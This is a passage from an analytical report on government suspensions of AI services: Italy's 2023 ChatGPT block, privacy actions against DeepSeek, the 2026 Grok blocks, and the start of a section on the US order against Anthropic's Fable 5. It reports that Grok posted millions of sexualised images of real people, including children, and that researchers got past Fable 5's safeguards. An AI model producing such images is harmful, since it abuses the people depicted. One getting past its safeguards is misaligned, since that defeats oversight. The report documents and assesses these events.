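The weighting may matter more. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a logarithm of the amounts, which reduces the influence of very active people. Bonabi and colleagues tracked total contributions, so a developer who uploads code a hundred times a week counts for far more than one who does so twice. Both results could be right if the heaviest contributors slowed down while others carried on, but neither group tested this.

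To account for drift before the block, as in the invented example, Kreitmeir and Raschky let Italy and the comparison countries each follow their own straight-line trend. Without those trends, their estimate changes from no overall effect to a clear gain, with Italians 1.2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, a rise of about 5%. They describe their results as stable across these versions, which is fair for less experienced developers but not for the overall finding.

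Bonabi and colleagues' estimate has a milder form of the problem. In the first two weeks of February, Italian developers were about 6% more productive, relative to the French and Portuguese, than they were just before the block. They correctly note that no single week's difference is statistically significant, but those two weeks still raise the baseline. If the baseline is only the four weeks before the block, their weekly estimates imply a fall of about 4% instead of 6.4%.

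Holidays are another possible explanation, since the first week of the block was also the run-up to Easter. Kreitmeir and Raschky stopped their count on the Thursday before Easter and found no comparable pattern in the same week of 2022. Bonabi and colleagues adjusted for the number of working days in each country but did not check an earlier Easter. Their weekly estimates show falls of about 8% in the first week and 7% in the fourth, with much smaller falls in between. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The holiday fell on a Tuesday in 2023, and an adjustment for working days would not account for Italians who also took the Monday off.

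Switching to other tools and getting around the block cannot explain why the two groups' findings conflict, because both groups studied Italians on the same days. Both groups also made errors about which other chatbots were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Google's Bard was still accessible, but it had not launched in the EU. Bonabi and colleagues wrote that Europeans had no other general-purpose chatbot, overlooking Bing's.

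Bonabi and colleagues tested whether Italians had switched to GitHub Copilot, which at the time only completed code as the programmer typed. If they had, productivity should have fallen less in the programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in those languages and by 8.5% in projects written in others. The researchers call these results similar, which is reasonable given the margins of error, but the drop was smaller in the supported languages, as it would be if some Italians had switched.

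Their test for VPNs is weaker. They looked only at the first week, assuming that few people would have set up a VPN so soon, but in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data, searches for VPNs were highest on the first working day.

The two larger datasets are both inconsistent with output having halved. Developers who had been on GitHub for many years maintained their total output during the block. Any average loss had disappeared within four weeks of ChatGPT's return. It is unclear from the data whether the average developer's output fell by a few percent during the block or didn't fall.

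### Did beginners lose or gain?

The findings differ most on less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that developers who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, about half the sample, did better without ChatGPT. They became about 2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, from a base of 23%. A measure of how often projects accepted their proposed changes rose by nearly half, from a low base. The gains peaked two days into the working week and then shrank.

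The economists suspect that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down by giving them wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues, which found mistakes in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Participants in that study overlooked mistakes 39% of the time. The economists also concede that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

The rise in accepted changes is their most statistically robust result, and it remains significant after the correction for multiple tests. But another of their checks casts doubt on its size. When they reran the comparison as if the block had begun a week earlier, the acceptance measure fell among less experienced Italians by about half as much as it later rose. That fall was only weakly significant, but it happened in the week used as the baseline for the real comparison. If the baseline was unusually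 low, part of the later rise was just a return to normal.

Less experienced Italians may also have worked longer. The time between their first and last action of the day grew by about eight minutes on average. Some of this increase is automatic, because people who are active on more days show longer spans. Still, the longer span makes it harder to say that they became more productive per hour.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for the newest quarter of accounts, whose productivity fell by 15.2% during the block. In the four weeks after ChatGPT returned, their productivity was still about 8.5% below its old level, although this figure is only weakly significant. Developers in the middle half and the most experienced quarter showed no significant fall.

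Experiments elsewhere mostly favour the second result. aleximas's *Who Uses AI (and How)?* reviews controlled studies in which AI tended to help less experienced workers most. In one study of 5,172 customer-support agents, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by 30% to 35% among the less experienced, while the best agents gained little. Answering customers is easier for a chatbot than writing working software, so this doesn't refute Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation. But Cui and colleagues found the same pattern among software developers who used Copilot. A loss for beginners is therefore more believable than a gain, though 15% may be too high.

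### Share prices and financial analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues studied how much investors expected the block to cost companies. They sorted companies by how much of their industry's work a chatbot could plausibly do. The exposed group was information companies and firms in professional, scientific and technical services. Finance also scored high, but the researchers left it out because that spring was turbulent for European banks. They matched each Italian company with one of similar size and profitability in the same industry elsewhere in Europe.

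Exposed Italian companies did an estimated 8.7% worse than less exposed ones, a result summarized as about 9%. Estimates using other definitions of exposure, such as how often managers talked about AI, ranged from 6.8% to 9.2% worse.

The 8.7% figure combines two gaps between more and less exposed companies. During those weeks, exposed companies did 4.7% better than less exposed ones in the rest of Europe and about 4% worse in Italy. More than half of the figure therefore comes from gains abroad that Italian companies missed.

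Lost work cannot explain a figure this large. Suppose a company is worth twenty times its yearly profit. Losing a whole month's profit would reduce its value by one 240th, or about 0.4%. Investors must have been worried about something longer-lasting, such as stricter regulation of AI in Italy, or reacting to other news. The researchers found no notable recovery in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation but not the temporary loss of a tool.

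Shares in Expert.ai, a Milan-listed software company that had launched a product incorporating GPT in February 2023, fell by about 8% on the day the block was announced. Products built on OpenAI's models apparently kept working, so the fall seems to reflect fear rather than lost access.

The researchers tried to rule out other causes by looking at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. Exposed companies had not done worse then, which makes it less likely that they simply react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. The researchers also found larger losses among small and young companies, and suggested that ChatGPT had been helping these firms catch up with bigger rivals.

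Bertomeu and his coauthors found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from WashU, where Bertomeu teaches, reported that the ban had harmed firms' productivity. But their study measured share prices, and nobody has yet measured the productivity of Italian companies during the block.

The paper's evidence on financial analysts is better. The researchers compared analysts based in Italy with those based abroad who covered the same Italian company, so both groups were reacting to the same business news. During the block, the Italy-based group's likelihood of issuing a forecast for a company fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign-based group's. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, which usually means that some traders know more than others. It widened less for companies with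 many foreign shareholders, who still had ChatGPT.

The study appeared in a journal two years later as *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its abstract is about analysts and investors and does not mention the 9% figure. The researchers had added a test of whether analysts stopped using AI. Detection software found fewer signs of AI-written text in analysts' reports in Italy during the block. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted.

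Detection software makes many mistakes, but if its error rate is steady, they largely cancel out in this kind of comparison. This is the only one of the studies to link the order to less use of AI, and less use of AI to less work. It is therefore the most convincing evidence that losing ChatGPT hampered Italian professionals, although it covers a small, specialised group. The working paper's sample had 177 analysts, about a third of them in Italy.

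### From a 2023 chatbot to agents in 2026

In spring 2023, programmers who used ChatGPT typed a question, read the answer and copied the useful parts into their own code. Losing ChatGPT meant going back to the search engines and forums they had used the previous autumn.

In 2026 many programmers hand whole tasks to agents, AI systems that plan, write and test code over many steps with little supervision. If the model behind an agent becomes unavailable, the task stops halfway, and the programmer may have to take over code they did not write. A suspension would also affect many more people than Italy's did. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 executives, found that more than half of the companies had already invested in AI. An average effect across all workers would therefore include fewer unaffected people.

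The possible lag among beginners is more worrying now than it was in 2023. If people who had used ChatGPT for only a few months did take more than four weeks to recover, people who have learned to program entirely with agents could take longer. Nobody can estimate how much longer from the Italian data, because no one had learned that way yet.

A suspension is easier to bear now than in 2023, when Italians had few substitutes for ChatGPT, because someone who loses one model can usually choose among several strong ones. Model gateway traffic from June 2026, after Anthropic switched off Fable 5, is better evidence than the Italian data of how quickly people switch. But a VPN doesn't help when the provider shuts a model down everywhere.

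The 6.4% estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a suspension would do now. It could be far too low for a team whose agents all depend on one model, and too high for a team that can switch to another model the same morning.

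## DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany, 2025

DeepSeek's chatbot briefly overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app in January 2025. Over the next five months, privacy authorities in Italy, South Korea and Germany objected to how the Chinese company handled their residents' data. The app disappeared from app stores in Italy, was absent from those in South Korea for ten weeks, and remained available in Germany.

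### Italy

On 28 January the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it got the data, what legal basis it had and whether it kept the data in China. It also asked about training data. QuotidianoPiù (2025) reported that DeepSeek had 20 days to answer. DeepSeek replied the next day that European law did not apply to it, that it had no plans to enter the Italian market and that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores.

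DeepSeek took the app down itself after receiving a list of questions, a day before the order of 30 January. The order mattered mainly for the website and the accounts of people who had already registered.

The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers a service to people inside it, and the Garante considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek did. It therefore identified several violations. DeepSeek had not answered the Garante's main questions, although companies must cooperate with the authority. Its privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. It had also not appointed a representative in the EU, which the GDPR generally requires of foreign companies that serve people there, so the Garante had nobody in Europe to deal with.

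### South Korea's pause

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea, where it had launched on 15 January. The Personal Information Protection Commission sent it questions on 31 January and started testing the service. DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm as its local agent on 10 February and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The commission expected the fixes to take a long time and recommended a pause in the meantime. Downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February.

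In its statement, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025), the commission described the pause as a way to keep use of the app from spreading. It did not claim that the pause would protect everyone, and it only warned existing app and web users.

Nam Seok, who led the investigation, was probably wrong to say that DeepSeek had no suitable way to block copies of the app already on phones. The app does not work without DeepSeek's servers, and DeepSeek could have refused connections from South Korea, as OpenAI had done for Italy. That would have blocked most people, though not VPN users. Nam also told reporters that he knew of no other country where DeepSeek had suspended its service voluntarily, The Asia Business Daily reported, but DeepSeek had told the Garante more than two weeks earlier that it had itself removed the app in Italy.

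### What the commission found and what DeepSeek changed

The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking or telling the users. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. It received information about users' devices and networks, as well as everything they typed into the chatbot.

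DeepSeek replied that it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The commission answered that this did not require the text of people's prompts. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) quotes the commission as saying DeepSeek gave assurances that Volcano operates separately from ByteDance and that the data would not be used for marketing.

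Sending data abroad was not the violation in itself. Nam pointed out that ChatGPT does so too, and that DeepSeek's fault was "failed to inform users or obtain permission", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) quoted him. DeepSeek fixed most of the problems before the app returned:

| Problem | What DeepSeek did | Date in 2025 |
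| --- | --- | --- |
| Users could not keep their prompts out of AI training | Added an opt-out | 17 March |
| Privacy policy lacked required details, such as how DeepSeek deletes data | Sent the commission a revised policy | 28 March |
| Volcano received the text of prompts | Stopped sending it | 10 April |
| No age check, although DeepSeek said it did not collect data from under-14s | Added one | During the inspection |
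| Policy was only in Chinese and English | Published a Korean version | 28 April |
| Users did not know about the four foreign recipients | Disclosed them and let users refuse the transfers | 28 April |
| Volcano still held old prompts | Commission recommended immediate deletion | Not verified by 28 April |

The policy had also listed users' typing patterns and rhythms among the data DeepSeek collected. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never collected them anywhere and had written the clause while it was still designing the service. It then deleted the clause.

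The commission made its main demands in a "corrective recommendation". This is not binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, it counts as a legally enforceable order, and the company has 60 days to report what it has done.

Downloads resumed on 28 April, 72 days after they had stopped, without the commission's formal approval. The commission told Reuters that DeepSeek had made the decision itself and was free to do so after following the commission's advice at least in part. A commission official said that further documents were needed to confirm that the old prompts had been deleted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

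Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. It bases that date on the final round of a competition for good work by government bodies, so the entry is poor evidence that anyone had checked the deletion.

The commission was still criticizing DeepSeek in September 2026. NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026) reported that the commission had told five companies, including OpenAI, to improve how they handle privacy requests. All five had received poor marks in its 2025 review of privacy policies. DeepSeek now had a policy in Korean, but it had answered a Korean user's privacy question in Chinese.

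### Who the download ban protected

Use of the app in South Korea had fallen by more than half before the pause. The analytics service Mobile Index counted 191,556 Korean users on 28 January and 74,688 a week later, according to The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet*. New installations fell even faster, from 171,257 a day to 20,452. The newspaper attributed the decline to warnings from public bodies and companies, but people may also have tried the app once and lost interest. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reported that monthly downloads later fell by more than 72% in China too, a drop that no ban explains.

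It's also unclear whether the pause led anyone to use ChatGPT. The Asia Business Daily linked it to a rise in ChatGPT's daily Korean users, from 760,766 on 16 February to 855,979 two days later. But 16 February was a Sunday, when fewer people are at work, and DeepSeek downloads had stopped the day before. Comparing Tuesdays is fairer. ChatGPT's users grew by 22% in the week to 4 February and by 16% over the next two weeks, which included the start of the pause. The 22% figure is probably inflated because it starts from a day in the Lunar New Year holiday, but ChatGPT was clearly already growing before the pause.

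These counts end three days into the pause. They cannot show how many existing users kept using the app or how many people returned to it in April.

The commission estimated that DeepSeek had improperly sent abroad the data of around 1.5 million people. It also estimated that about 50,000 people used the app each day over a month, which adds up to 1.5 million over 30 days. If the commission calculated its total this way, it counted someone who used the app on ten days as ten people. The true figure could still be large, since the Associated Press reported about 1.2 million smartphone users in a single week of January. That is hard to reconcile with 50,000 users a day, so none of these totals is very reliable.

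The pause left existing users exposed and protected only those potential new users who would have installed the app but didn't use the website instead. The website was still available and carried the same risk, so the commission's warning covered web users too. By February the pause had fewer potential new users to protect than it would have had in late January, when installations peaked.

The second part of the claim is true for the first eight weeks. Volcano kept receiving prompts until 10 April, and existing users had only the commission's advice to protect them. But they also benefited from DeepSeek's changes before new users could, since the training opt-out arrived six weeks before downloads resumed.

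The better argument for the pause is that it gave DeepSeek a reason to comply faster. Ko Hak-su, the commission's chair, said in March that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply, The Asia Business Daily reported. But DeepSeek had hired its local agent and admitted its mistakes before downloads stopped, so it might have made the same changes without a pause, perhaps more slowly.

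### Germany: asking Apple and Google

The Berlin data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, got no such cooperation from DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025 she gave the company the choice of removing its apps from the German stores, stopping its data transfers to China, or meeting the legal conditions for them. It did none of these. Her office decided against a fine because it could not have enforced one in China, according to Matussek in *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany*.

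On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 16 lets anyone report illegal material to the platform that carries it. The platform has to review the report and decide what to do, but it does not have to remove anything.

The Berlin commissioner's case rested on the GDPR's rules for sending data out of the EU. A company may send data to another country if the EU has formally recognised that country's data protection as adequate, or if the company provides suitable safeguards of its own. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) found that DeepSeek had no convincing evidence of equivalent protection there, given the Chinese authorities' wide access to company data and users' lack of enforceable rights.

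Apple and Google refused to block the app. In her annual report, the *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, Kamp announced a complaint against the refusals under Article 20 of the same law. Apple and Google handle such complaints through their own internal systems. If they refused again, she could turn to an outside dispute-settlement body, but its decisions would not bind them. At the end of 2025, the app was not suspended in Germany, and the commissioner was still seeking a suspension.

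Theodore Christakis, the legal scholar who also criticised the ChatGPT ruling in Rome, thinks Kamp chose the wrong tool. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that an Article 16 notice leaves Apple and Google to settle a difficult privacy dispute, and that the same app could end up illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. He would prefer a binding Article 9 order, which a company could challenge in court, but only for companies that have no EU base and refuse to cooperate. DeepSeek seems to fit that description.

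This criticism is convincing, since the notice achieved nothing in six months. His other objection is weaker. He argues that DeepSeek made no "transfer" in the legal sense, because it collected the data directly from users in Germany. But Kamp complained that DeepSeek then passed the data to other companies in China that process it on its behalf, and that second step may well count as a transfer. The Garante had avoided the question by treating storage in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules.

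### The same model on other companies' servers

None of the three authorities could withdraw DeepSeek's open-weight model from circulation. DeepSeek had published it under the MIT licence, as Microsoft notes in its report on AI adoption in 2025. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. The full version of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, is far too large for a home computer, so most people who want to use it without DeepSeek need another company to run it. Microsoft and Amazon both added R1 to their cloud platforms at the end of January 2025, around the time of the Italian order.

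A person who uses one of these copies sends their prompts to the company that runs it. No data has to go to DeepSeek or Volcano, which removes the concern that all three authorities shared. A host with offices in the EU is also much easier to regulate, because an authority there can fine it and expect to collect.

However, a new host gets only part of DeepSeek's safeguards. Training can teach a model to refuse some requests, and those refusals come with the download. Age checks, privacy controls and filters that check answers are separate software on the provider's servers, so the new host doesn't get them. A committee of the US House of Representatives attributed DeepSeek's political censorship partly to automated filtering, which another host would lose, and partly to biases built into the model, which would remain.

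The changes DeepSeek made for South Korea were all to its own service, so they do not apply when someone else hosts the model. A large cloud company may well have better protections than DeepSeek's, but a small website may have none, and the model's licence does not require any.

Hosts can also change the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. Most people outside China would probably call that an improvement, but similar retraining can make a model stop refusing to help with dangerous requests.

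Moving the model to another host also does not remove personal data that it absorbed in training. Kamp's annual report warns that it may be impossible to erase such data from a language model without deleting or retraining the model. For a published open-source model, that would mean deleting or replacing every copy.

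## Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, 2026

The governments that blocked Grok in January 2026 were mostly protecting people who did not use it, whereas the authorities that acted against DeepSeek were protecting its users. Users of X, Elon Musk's social media platform, had been telling Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok had posted the results publicly. The blocks lasted 5 days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. X had restricted Grok's image tools before the first block began, and researchers were still finding sexualised images of real people after the last block ended.

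### How the images spread

Grok has a public account on X. Anyone can tag it in a reply under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and Grok posts the altered picture in the same thread. Making a fake like this used to require a separate tool, a copy of the photo and somewhere to publish the result. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that on X a single reply replaced all three.

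Musk announced Grok's image-editing feature on 24 December 2025. Users could edit an image without the original poster's permission or knowledge, according to the timeline in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* by Harrison Dupré (2026). Requests to put women in bikinis rose sharply over the following week, and on 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

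Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Their newspaper, the *New York Times*, used AI models to classify 525,000 of these images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000. Bouchaud (2026) had already studied a sample of the same size in *Grok Unleashed*, for the research group AI Forensics. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

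| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of the sample |
| *New York Times* | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |
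| Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |

These results agree fairly well. The *New York Times* estimate averages about 8,300 images an hour over its period and CCDH's about 11,400, and CCDH used the broader definition. None of the counts establishes how many images showed a real person who had not consented. Consent is probably less uncertain than whether the person was real, because Fontana and colleagues later read 1,526 successful requests for such images and found only 57 in which the user claimed to be the person pictured.

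The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Still, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that traces child abuse material, confirmed finding sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January.

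### Three orders in a week

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January requiring technical safeguards and better moderation. It cited Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which prohibits obscene and grossly offensive content online. X replied on 7 and 9 January. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the MCMC objected that X relied mainly on users to report bad images and had not dealt with risks in the tool's design. It restricted access to Grok on 11 January and appointed lawyers to start legal proceedings.

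The MCMC was right about user reports, because nobody can report an image until Grok has posted it, and the person in the picture may be the last to see it. X also had a poor record of acting on reports. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X and saw none removed within three weeks. X quickly removed images that they reported as copyright violations instead.

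Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs had blocked Grok the day before, on 10 January. It relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. The ministry also summoned X to explain itself, according to Ashri's article in the newspaper *Kompas*, *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm “Deepfake” di Indonesia* (2026).

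The Philippines acted last, on 16 January, under its Cybercrime Prevention Act. Officials gave the telecommunications commission 24 hours to cut access to Grok. Henry Aguda, who heads the department that asked for the block, told reporters that the president wanted fast action where the public was being harmed, SunStar reported. X had announced on 14 January that Grok's account would stop editing pictures of real people into bikinis.

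### What the blocks could reach

People could use Grok on its website, in its own app or inside X, and the governments were vague about which of these they were restricting. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, announced a block on "the Grok application" without saying which services it included. MLex's *Indonesia temporarily cuts access to Grok AI feature on X platform* (2026) reported the same announcement as a block on the feature inside X. In Malaysia, the MCMC had suspended Grok on both X and xAI, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot*, but its statement ending the restriction mentioned only "the Grok application on the X platform". The Philippine request referred only to access to Grok.

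Internet providers can block Grok's website and app because each connects to addresses of its own. The Grok account on X, which had produced millions of images, was the part of Grok that the governments were least able to block by themselves. Its pictures are ordinary posts, and because X's traffic is encrypted, a provider can't distinguish them from other posts. A provider can block all of X, but none of the three governments ordered this. X can also switch the account off in a particular country, but it is unclear whether it did so.

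When *Kompas* tried Grok at 7 a.m. on 12 January, two days into the Indonesian block, the chatbot still answered questions on its website and inside X. Only paying subscribers could use its image tools, a restriction X itself had imposed. The newspaper suggested that the block was too new to have reached everyone, and that some people were using VPNs. Many Indonesians also complained that direct messages on X had stopped working. This may have been a coincidence, or internet providers may have blocked an address that X needed for other things. One early test can't show how well the block worked over the following three weeks.

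Even a complete block of Grok in Indonesia would not have protected Indonesians from users in other countries. Someone in London could still have asked Grok to undress a woman from Jakarta in a photo, and her friends could have seen the picture on X.

The blocks also covered everything else Grok does. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of 41,000 public exchanges, in which people mostly used Grok to look things up, check facts and argue. Other chatbots can do most of this, so the loss was probably small for most people. However, no study seems to have measured it in the way the Italian ChatGPT studies did.

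### What the companies promised

All three governments restored access after assurances from X or xAI.

| Country | Restored | What the company undertook | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philippines | 21 January | At first, no manipulation of content at all; then tighter limits on prompts about real people | Monitoring by three agencies |
| Malaysia | 23 January | Confirmed that the required safety measures were in place | Continuous monitoring; firm action on any violation |
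| Indonesia | 1 February | Sent a letter setting out four groups of measures | Continuous testing; a new block if X fell short |

xAI's commitment to the Philippines narrowed within days. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) quoted Renato Paraiso of the country's cybercrime centre as saying that Grok would "no longer allow any content manipulation". Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) likewise described a commitment to remove the image-manipulation tools. But Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) described only stricter moderation and tighter restrictions on prompts involving real people. Removing the tools would prevent Grok from undressing people in photos, but restricting them works only if the filters do. Paraiso said that officials had checked the safeguards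 and were satisfied, although his department based its conclusion on information from xAI.

Malaysia's terms were even less specific. Officials met X on 21 January, and X told them it had done what they required. Wong (2026), in *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*, reported that the MCMC lifted the restriction based on these explanations and "initial confirmations", but the article did not name any of the measures.

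Indonesia kept Grok blocked the longest. Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026) reported on 27 January that the country was still waiting for X to confirm that it would comply. X then sent a letter, and the ministry allowed Grok to return under conditions. Alexander Sabar, the official in charge, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision", according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* quoted him as saying that the ministry could review the decision at any time.

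### Whether Grok still made the images

Under X's changes of 14 January, Grok's account on X would stop editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. In places where such images are illegal, X and xAI would also stop users from generating them. The worldwide limit did not cover Grok's standalone app or website.

The first part had some effect. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website continued to produce sexual images in private.

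Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test in which nine Reuters reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, often after a warning that the person was vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, it did so for 29 of 43. The fall from 82% to 67% is small enough that it could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical requests. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

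Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence on Grok's public output after all three blocks had ended. They collected a rolling sample of conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March, and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In about 3% of these, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had made it. An AI model flagged likely cases, and a person checked each one. Such cases appeared throughout the period, and on one day they exceeded 6% of the conversations analysed.

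The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so they do not show a fall in abuse. CCDH counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which the user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person. Fontana and colleagues also left out conversations in which Grok made no image, so they could not measure how often it refused.

Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases in the data, so suspending their accounts could have prevented many cases with little effort.

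The problem persisted months later. In June 2026, Social Media Today reported that *Wired* had reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens that led to sexualised images and videos, some made without the consent of the people depicted.

None of these tests took place in Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. Grok may have been stricter there, because X had promised extra limits where the images were illegal. The three governments said they would keep monitoring, but none appears to have published its findings.

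### Countries that did not block Grok

SunStar's report on the Philippine block also wrongly listed South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union as places that had banned Grok.

India got an early concession from X without blocking Grok. On 2 January its IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing about obscene content, and it later judged X's answer inadequate. By 11 January X had accepted its mistake and promised to follow Indian law, according to government sources cited in LexisNexis' *X 'accepts its mistake', assures it will comply with Indian laws* (2026). About 3,500 pieces of content had been blocked. Malaysia obtained roughly the same result 12 days later, though India's account also comes from officials with an interest in showing results.

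South Korea's Media and Communications Commission issued a narrower order on 14 January, requiring X to set up measures to protect young people from harmful content on Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Media and Communications Commission ordered X to establish safety measures* (2026). Koreans kept access to the rest of the service, but a youth-protection order does little for adult women, who were most of the people in the pictures.

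The United Kingdom moved more slowly but could do more damage to X. Ofcom, the media regulator, contacted X by 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ng and Tarigan (2026) reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* that Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and that a court could block the whole site. The government also announced plans to criminalise supplying tools for creating nude images without consent. In early February Ofcom was still investigating, and Reuters reporters in Britain had just shown that Grok would still put a colleague in a bikini. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, too late to have prompted the changes of 14 January.

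### Why X changed Grok

X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users before any of the blocks, so the blocks can't have caused that first restriction. Conger and colleagues reported that the restriction significantly reduced the number of images. The threat of a block could have prompted it, but by then X was also facing demands or investigations from India, France, the European Commission, Ofcom and Malaysia.

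The blocks may have contributed to the second restriction, on 14 January, which came four days after Indonesia's order and three days after Malaysia's. But it also came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, and the British threat covered all of X, not just Grok. X could have satisfied Indonesia and Malaysia by limiting Grok in those two countries, so its decision to restrict the public account worldwide suggests it was responding to more than the two blocks.

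Wider international pressure therefore best explains why X acted, while the company's own decisions explain what it changed. X had launched the editing feature without adequate safeguards. It first limited the feature to paying users, and its later changes left the app and website largely unchanged.

The timing can't show how much any one government contributed. Both restrictions on the public account applied worldwide, so no country can serve as the unaffected group in a difference-in-differences comparison. The number of images might also have fallen without any restriction, as people lost interest.

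RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, called the blocks a sign that Southeast Asian states were becoming early movers in regulating AI. Malaysia moved quickly, blocking Grok eight days after its first notice. X had answered the notices by pointing to user reports, but it met with officials ten days after the block. Indonesia got its commitments in writing. The blocks strengthened the governments' bargaining position, but showing that they also made Grok safer would have required repeating the Reuters test from Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila after access returned.

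## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

A letter from the US Department of Commerce led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world. Five months earlier, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had been able to block Grok only within their own borders. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model, with strict limits on cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 was less restricted and available only to selected organisations for defending their systems. Researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government feared that foreign military intelligence services would exploit the models. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on the market could do everything the researchers had demonstrated. Fable 5 returned after 19 days with a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique but also interrupts ordinary programming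 more often.

### From release to return

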